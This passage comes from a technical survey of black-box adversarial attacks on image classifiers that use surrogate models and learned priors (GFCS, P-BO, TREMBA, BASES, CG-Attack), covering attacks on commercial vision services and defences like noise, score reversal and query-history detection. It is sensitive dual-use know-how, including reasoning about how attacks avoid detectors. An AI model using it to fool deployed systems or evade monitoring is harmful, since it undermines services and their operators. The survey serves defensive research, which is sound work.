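3. If neither works for any surrogate, the attacker tries gradients of randomly weighted sums of the surrogate's class scores, until one of them improves the loss. The next step then starts again with the margin gradient.

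For an ImageNet surrogate, the third step searches at most 1,000 dimensions, one per class, instead of the 268,203 pixel values of an Inception-v3 image.

With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, untargeted GFCS attacks took a median of 6 queries on VGG-16, 4 on ResNet-50 and 18 on Inception-v3, and succeeded on at least 98.6% of images. The perturbation's Euclidean norm was limited to about that of a 0.032 change to every pixel value. With four surrogates, the median on Inception-v3 fell to 9. Most images needed only the margin gradient, but without the fallback, the success rate with one surrogate fell to 58.6% on VGG-16 and 38.3% on Inception-v3.

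Lord and colleagues also tested whether the surrogate has to compute a new gradient for each image. They collected gradients on a set of images, extracted the most important patterns and used them as fixed directions in SimBA. These learned directions worked better than single pixels but no better than SimBA's hand-made low-frequency waves, which need no surrogate. GFCS needed far fewer queries than either. At least in this kind of search, the surrogate's benefit therefore came from computing the gradient at the current image rather than from learning fixed directions in advance.

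They left TREMBA out of their tests because its tanh function limits the change to each pixel value, whereas their bound was Euclidean. Their medians can't be compared directly with CG-Attack's average of 140 on ImageNet, because both the norm and the type of average differ.

### Predicting the loss away from the current image

One objection to P-RGF is that a gradient can mislead because it describes the loss only near the current image. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on P-RGF, return to this problem in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*. Their attack, P-BO (prior-guided Bayesian optimisation), uses the surrogate's loss over the whole set of allowed images.

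Bayesian optimisation predicts the result of a query before sending it and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Let $f(x)$ be a score that rises as the attack gets closer to success, such as the margin loss with its sign reversed, and let $f'(x)$ be the same score on the surrogate. After $T$ queries, P-BO predicts

$$\mu_T(x)=f'(x)+\mathbf{k}_T(x)^{\top}\mathbf{K}_T^{-1}(\mathbf{y}_T-\mathbf{y}'_T).$$

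The vectors $\mathbf{y}_T$ and $\mathbf{y}'_T$ hold the target's and the surrogate's scores for the images queried so far. The vector $\mathbf{k}_T(x)$ measures how similar $x$ is to each of those images, and the matrix $\mathbf{K}_T$ measures how similar they are to one another. P-BO starts from the surrogate's score for $x$ and corrects it using the surrogate's errors on similar images. It then queries the image with the highest predicted score plus $\beta$ times the uncertainty.

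Suppose the attacker has queried one image, which scored −2 on the surrogate and −3 on the target, an error of −1. Image P has a surrogate score of −0.5 and a similarity of 0.8 to the queried image. Image Q has a surrogate score of −1.0 and a similarity of 0.1.

| Image | Surrogate's score | Corrected prediction | Uncertainty | Sum with $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.60 | −0.7 |
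| Q | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.99 | −0.1 |

A transfer attack would choose P, but P-BO chooses Q because the surrogate overestimated how well an image very similar to P would work, and P-BO has little information about the region around Q.

A bad surrogate can make the attack worse than it would be with no prior. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the attack's total regret, which is the sum, over all queries, of how far each score falls short of the best possible score. The bound is proportional to the size of $f-f'$. If the two functions are unrelated and equally large, $f-f'$ is about 1.4 times as large as $f$, so the bound is about 40% larger than with no surrogate. P-BO therefore multiplies $f'$ by a coefficient that minimises the bound. For an unrelated surrogate the best coefficient is zero, and the attack becomes ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

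On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues report that P-BO reaches a 100% success rate with fewer than 20 queries on average. CG-Attack averaged 53 queries in its untargeted closed-set tests on the same dataset. These figures come from separate papers, so different surrogates and target models may explain part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues point out that P-BO needs no extra data, whereas a generator needs a training set that the attacker may not have.

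### Generators against direct use of surrogates

The test by Cai and colleagues allows the closest comparison with TREMBA. It used targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with perturbations limited to 16 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale and a limit of 500 queries. "Transfer, then Square" starts from one perturbation made for all the surrogates and runs Square Attack if that perturbation fails. The table gives success rates, average queries per success and, in brackets, average queries over all images, counting each failure as 500.

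| Attack | Surrogates | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 4 | 89.2%, 92 (136) | 90.5%, 70 (111) | 85.1%, 100 (160) |
| GFCS | 20 | 89.1%, 101 (144) | 95.2%, 76 (96) | 92.9%, 86 (115) |
| Transfer, then Square | 20 | 64.7%, 34 (199) | 83.8%, 25 (102) | 84.3%, 25 (99) |
| BASES | 20 | 95.9%, 3.0 (23) | 99.4%, 1.8 (5) | 99.7%, 1.8 (3) |

On DenseNet-121, TREMBA needed fewer queries than GFCS when only successful attacks were averaged, but GFCS needed fewer when failures were included. With failures included, even the simple combination did better than TREMBA on two of the three targets. BASES was far ahead on every measure, even though it stopped after 50 queries and the table counts each of its failures as 500 queries.

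The comparison was unequal, however. TREMBA's generators were trained on 4 surrogates, while the other attacks used 20. Cai and colleagues also reused Huang and Zhang's original generators, which were apparently trained for a norm bound half as large as the one in this comparison. TREMBA targeted one of the six classes that had a generator, while the other attacks used the target labels that came with the images.

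With 4 surrogates instead of 20, BASES was still better than TREMBA at low query counts, but TREMBA reached a higher success rate with more queries. This is probably the fairest summary of how the two methods compare, and it is consistent with the DifAttack tests, where BASES had only three surrogates and low success rates.

BASES also replaces many queries with computation. Generating one query with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, so a typical three-query attack took about 54 seconds. At that rate, a generator that took ten hours to train would need less total computing time after about 670 images, ignoring the short time needed to run it, but it would still use more queries. With 4 surrogates, BASES took 2.4 seconds per query.

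To compare their attack with others that learn from known classifiers in other ways, Cai and colleagues used the same 16 tiny-ImageNet surrogate classifiers that Ma and colleagues had used to train the Simulator. They don't say whether they reran the other attacks. Bandits uses no surrogate.

| Attack | DenseNet-121, untargeted | DenseNet-121, targeted | ResNeXt-101, untargeted | ResNeXt-101, targeted |
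|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 99.2%, 964 | 85.1%, 2,724 | 94.1%, 1,737 | 72.2%, 3,550 |
| Meta Attack | 71.1%, 3,789 | 24.2%, 5,420 | 33.8%, 4,101 | 21.0%, 5,440 |
| Simulator Attack | 99.4%, 811 | 89.8%, 1,959 | 96.8%, 1,380 | 84.9%, 2,558 |
| BASES | 100%, 1.0 | 100%, 1.5 | 100%, 1.0 | 100%, 2.0 |

An attacker who has the 16 classifiers would do better to attack them directly and transfer the results than to train a Simulator on them, because transfer takes one or two queries to the target instead of hundreds or thousands. However, the task favours transfer, since all 16 classifiers had the same training data as the targets, and three were larger models from the same family as DenseNet-121.

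Direct attacks lose some of this advantage when the target is less familiar. In another test, Cai and colleagues used the 20 surrogates to prepare a sequence of up to 50 perturbations on VGG-19, then tried them in order on classifiers that return only a label. Nearly all targeted attacks succeeded on five of the six classifiers. On the sixth, the vision transformer ViT-L/16, the first perturbation worked on 18% of images and at least one in the sequence worked on 63%, even though one of the surrogates was a smaller model from the same family.

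In the untargeted ImageNet tests by Cai and colleagues, BASES averaged 1.2 queries with 20 surrogates, and TREMBA averaged 2.4 to 7.5 with four surrogates. When most attacks succeed on the first query, these averages mainly measure how well perturbations transfer. Targeted attacks on unfamiliar architectures, with the same few surrogates for every method, would better test whether training a generator is worthwhile.

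## Do the savings hold against deployed services and query defences?

Almost all the query counts so far come from attacks on classifiers that the researchers ran themselves. The owner of a commercial service keeps its training data secret, can alter the scores it returns, and can watch for suspicious queries. In two small tests on commercial services, attacks with trained generators had the highest success rates. Noisy or reshaped scores can seriously disrupt a search, but they hardly affect perturbations that work on the first query, which account for much of the saving from learned priors. However, most tests of these defences used attacks without a learned prior.

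### Two tests on commercial services

Huang and Zhang attacked Google Cloud Vision, a paid image-labelling service, with TREMBA and five other methods. They used 10 ImageNet photos and a norm bound of 0.05, and limited attacks to 500 queries per image because of the cost. An attack succeeded if it changed the service's top label.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 70% | 245 |
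| NES from a transferred perturbation | 70% | 114 |
| P-RGF | 50% | 324 |
| P-RGF from a transferred perturbation | 60% | 167 |
| AutoZOOM | 20% | 410 |
| TREMBA | 90% | 8 |

The gap between 8 and 114 queries probably reflects how many images each attack fooled more than how fast it searched. The paper's other tests report adjusted means, which penalise failures. If these figures are also adjusted, NES from a transferred perturbation averaged only about 4 queries on the seven images it fooled, and the corresponding version of P-RGF averaged about 1. TREMBA's advantage would then come from fooling two or three more images.

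With 10 images, such a difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 55% to nearly 100% for TREMBA and 35% to 93% for NES with a transferred start.

Feng and colleagues tested CG-Attack on Imagga, a service that tags photos with over 3,000 kinds of everyday objects. They used 20 ImageNet photos and again allowed 500 queries. To succeed, an attack had to remove all three original top labels from the returned list. The table shows ten of the eleven attacks they compared, and its last column counts each failure as 500 queries.

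| Attack | Success rate | Average queries, successes | Average queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | 85% | 76 | 139 |
| TREMBA | 65% | 87 | 232 |
| SimBA | 70% | 155 | 259 |
| Signhunter | 50% | 128 | 314 |
| NAttack | 50% | 147 | 323 |
| Bandits | 50% | 178 | 339 |
| P-RGF | 45% | 194 | 362 |
| Meta Attack | 40% | 312 | 425 |
| AdvFlow | 35% | 369 | 454 |
| NES | 30% | 373 | 462 |

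The 20-image test shows that CG-Attack works better here than NES, AdvFlow or Meta Attack, but it is too small to separate CG-Attack from SimBA. SimBA succeeded on 14 images to CG-Attack's 17, without a trained prior. AdvFlow and Meta Attack also use learned priors, yet both did worse than SimBA and Signhunter, so a learned prior doesn't guarantee an advantage on an unfamiliar service.

Neither test included Square Attack, the strongest baseline that uses no surrogate model. The two papers first appeared in 2019 and 2020, and both companies may have replaced their models since.

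### Returning less information

The simplest defence is to return only the top label, which forces the attacker to use a label-only attack and far more queries. However, ordinary users then lose the confidence scores that help them judge when the model is likely to be wrong. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, consider those scores necessary in practice.

Rounding the scores is a milder version of the same idea. If a pair of NES queries would return probabilities of 0.9742 and 0.9738 for the correct label, rounding to two decimals makes both 0.97, and the attacker learns nothing from the pair. Rounding should therefore hinder attacks most when each query changes the image only slightly and the model is very confident. It should affect a generator much less if the generator's perturbations change the scores by tens of percentage points, though this is inferred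 from how the attacks work, not measured.

### Why noise hurts the gradient estimate

A service can also add fresh Gaussian noise $\nu v$ to every incoming image before classifying it, where $\nu$ is the noise level, as Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) propose in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Two queries with the same image then return slightly different scores.

NES works with small differences between scores, so it is sensitive to such errors. If the two losses in pair $i$ contain errors $e_i$ and $e_i'$, the estimate for a linear loss with gradient $g$ becomes

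$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g\cdot\delta_i+\frac{e_i-e_i'}{2\sigma}\right)\delta_i .$$

The division by $2\sigma$ magnifies the errors when the attacker's steps are small. Noise on the image changes a linear loss by $\nu\,g\cdot v$, which has a standard deviation of $\nu\|g\|$. Repeating the earlier calculation with this extra term gives

$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1+d\left(1+\nu^2/2\sigma^2\right)}} .$$

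The bracket depends only on the ratio of the defender's noise $\nu$ to the attacker's step size $\sigma$. With $\nu=0.02$, a typical setting for the defence, and $\sigma=0.001$, the width that Dong and colleagues used for NES, the bracket equals 201, so the attacker needs about 200 times as many queries to find an equally good direction. With $\nu=\sigma$, the bracket is only 1.5.

Qin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the ratio by proving an upper bound on the number of queries. The bound grows with both the ratio and the number of dimensions. *Dashed Line Defense* objects that an upper bound can't show that an attack needs that many queries. However, failure rates in Qin and colleagues' experiments generally rose with the ratio, which supports its role.

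They also help settle an earlier disagreement. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) report in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that even small noise neutralises most query attacks, with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues think such results overestimate how well small noise works, because NES hardly ever failed on CIFAR-10 when the defender's noise and the attacker's steps were both 0.01.

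### Does a low-dimensional search suffer less?

Whether the savings hold depends on what the smaller space contains. The next table extends the earlier example of a 224 by 224 colour image and 100 random directions, with $\nu=0.02$. The pixel search uses $\sigma=0.001$, and the other two searches take steps of the same Euclidean length.

| Search space | Cosine without noise | Cosine with noise |
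|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 pixel values | 0.026 | 0.0018 |
| 512 random dimensions | 0.024 | 0.0018 |
| 512 dimensions that hold a quarter of the squared gradient | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Reducing the dimension alone does not protect the search from the noise. But in the third row, a typical step changes the loss about 8.6 times as much as a random pixel step, while the defender's noise has the same effect as before. The noise reduces the cosine by 93% for the pixel search and by a little under half for the search with the good prior.

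This calculation assumes a linear loss and applies equally to hand-made priors that capture as much of the gradient. Qin and colleagues tested seven attacks that don't use trained generators and deliberately left out attacks that use surrogates, so their results can't confirm the third row.

### Measured effects of random noise

The table shows untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, both undefended and defended with random noise ($\nu=0.02$). Qin and colleagues tuned each attack to work as well as possible against the defence. The norm bound was 0.05, and the query limit was 10,000. The averages include only successful attacks.

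| Attack | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 100%, 1,032 | 75.5%, 3,042 |
| Bandits | 98.0%, 329 | 46.4%, 391 |
| Signhunter | 97.0%, 264 | 68.6%, 661 |
| Square Attack | 100%, 77 | 89.9%, 82 |

Noise stopped more than half of the attacks by Bandits but only a tenth of those by Square Attack. Square Attack changes pixels by the full amount allowed, so the resulting changes in the loss are probably large compared with the noise. A generator that produces perturbations close to that limit may have the same advantage.

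For ordinary users, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet and from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues were able to raise $\nu$ to 0.05 by fine-tuning the classifier on noisy images, which cut NES's success rate on ImageNet to 57.9%. Square Attack still succeeded on 85.4% of images, and accuracy fell further, to 71.2%.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Chen and colleagues change the scores after classification instead of the image before it. Their defence, AAA (adversarial attack on attackers), divides the margin loss $L$ into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses its direction within each interval. In the basic version, the service reports scores with the margin

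$$L_{\text{reported}}=2\tau\left\lfloor L/\tau\right\rfloor+\tau-L .$$

The default $\tau$ is 6 logits. If an attacker lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, so the attacker discards a change that helped. The correct label still leads whenever its true margin is positive, so the predicted label stays the same.

AAA then adjusts the logits to approximate this margin while keeping the top label's confidence close to a calibrated value. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

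The next table compares defences on a CIFAR-10 classifier after 2,500 Square Attack queries per image, with a norm bound of 8/255. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Random noise | 91.1% | 6.3% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 11.0% | 67.4% |
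| AAA | 94.8% | 2.5% | 80.6% |

On average, AAA does not reduce accuracy, and it makes the confidence scores more reliable. It adds about 0.15 milliseconds of computing time per image. But good average calibration can hide errors in individual scores. Someone who ranks images by how clearly the model recognises them could get some pairs in the wrong order, because the defence works by reversing such comparisons.

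*Dashed Line Defense* proposes a newer mapping that jumps between two branches within each interval, so a lower reported margin sometimes means the attack is closer to success and sometimes means it is further away. The paper tests the mapping against Square Attack on three ImageNet classifiers, with a norm bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table shows accuracy on images that the undefended WideResNet-50 classified correctly. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across the standard attack and three modified versions.

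| Defence | No attack | Standard Square Attack | Strongest of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise, $\nu=0.02$ | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, basic version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, smoother version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed line | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The last column shows that attackers who adapt to a defence can greatly weaken it. The dashed-line figures come from the defence's own designers, and other attackers may find stronger adaptations.

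### How attacks with surrogates fare

Chen and colleagues, like Qin and colleagues, set aside attacks that use pretrained surrogates because they think an attacker can't realistically obtain the target's training data. CG-Attack's test on Imagga weakens this argument. The attack used ordinary ImageNet classifiers as surrogates and still fooled the service, whose training data was unknown, on 17 of 20 images.

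The closest test in the AAA paper uses QueryNet, which trains local copies of the target from its outputs. After 100 queries per image on CIFAR-10, a model defended by AAA kept 50.0% accuracy under QueryNet and 81.4% under Square Attack. Without AAA, accuracy was 13.5% under QueryNet and 39.4% under Square Attack. AAA still helps against an attacker with a local model, but QueryNet causes many more errors than Square Attack does.

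Zheng and colleagues' benchmark provides the most direct evidence on learned priors. They ran targeted attacks on ImageNet, with up to 100,000 queries per image, against adversarially trained models, random noise and both versions of AAA. Noise mostly raised the number of queries, while AAA sharply reduced success rates. MCG, whose generator supplies a starting perturbation, succeeded most often and used the fewest queries. Its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on an undefended ResNet-50. The benchmark shares an author with both MCG and Random Noise Defense, so independent replication would be useful.

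Part of MCG's resilience probably comes from its starting perturbations. AAA and the dashed-line defence leave the predicted label unchanged, so a perturbation that fools the classifier without them also fools it with them. In the closed-set CIFAR-10 tests, a single draw from CG-Attack's pretrained flow fooled the classifier on most images. AAA would not have prevented any of these misclassifications. Random noise might have prevented some by shifting an image back across the decision boundary.

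Even on Imagga, many of CG-Attack's successes may not have depended on the scores. The median was 21 queries, which matches one initial query plus the first batch of 20 candidates. The attack draws that batch before it uses any scores to update its search. If Feng and colleagues counted queries this way, at least half of the successful attacks relied only on whether the original labels had disappeared, and reshaping the scores would not have stopped them.

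The defences should matter more for targeted attacks, in which the first perturbation usually fails and the attacker has to search. They should also matter more when the surrogates are less like the target. Running CG-Attack or TREMBA with a fixed prior against AAA, and counting first-query successes separately, would show how much of the query saving remains.

### Detecting repeated queries

A service can also look for attacks with a query-history detector, which stores recent images and flags new ones that closely resemble them, because an attacker sends many variations of one photo while most users don't. Qin and colleagues point out that storing and comparing a long history takes a lot of storage and computation. Unlike adding noise, this defence leaves ordinary users' scores unchanged, but it may flag someone who innocently uploads several similar photos.

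A learned prior doesn't make the queries less alike. If every candidate lies within a norm bound of 0.05 around the same photo, no pixel value can differ by more than 0.1 between any two candidates, whether they come from pixel noise or from a generator. A learned prior may still help by letting the attacker send fewer queries. *Dashed Line Defense* notes that detection limits how many queries an attacker can make, which makes query efficiency more valuable.

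The average number of queries is a poor guide to the risk of detection, however, because the risk also depends on how the queries are distributed across images. Consider a hypothetical detector that has a 1% chance of flagging each query, independently of the others, although real detectors compare queries with one another. Attack A needs 76 queries on every image. Attack B needs one query on 85% of images and uses 500 on the rest, so it also averages about 76. Attack A goes undetected on 47% of images, and attack B on 84%.

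Attacks that start from a good transferred perturbation resemble attack B in that they leave little to detect on easy images but send many near-duplicate queries on hard ones. In the Imagga test, CG-Attack used all 500 queries on three of the 20 images. If the service closes an account after one alarm, those three images could end the campaign, however few queries the other 17 needed.

All of this is inference about how learned priors would fare. Neither Huang and Zhang nor Feng and colleagues report whether Google or Imagga flagged any of their queries. A useful test would run attacks with and without learned priors against the same query-history detector and count how many images each attack gets misclassified before the first alarm.
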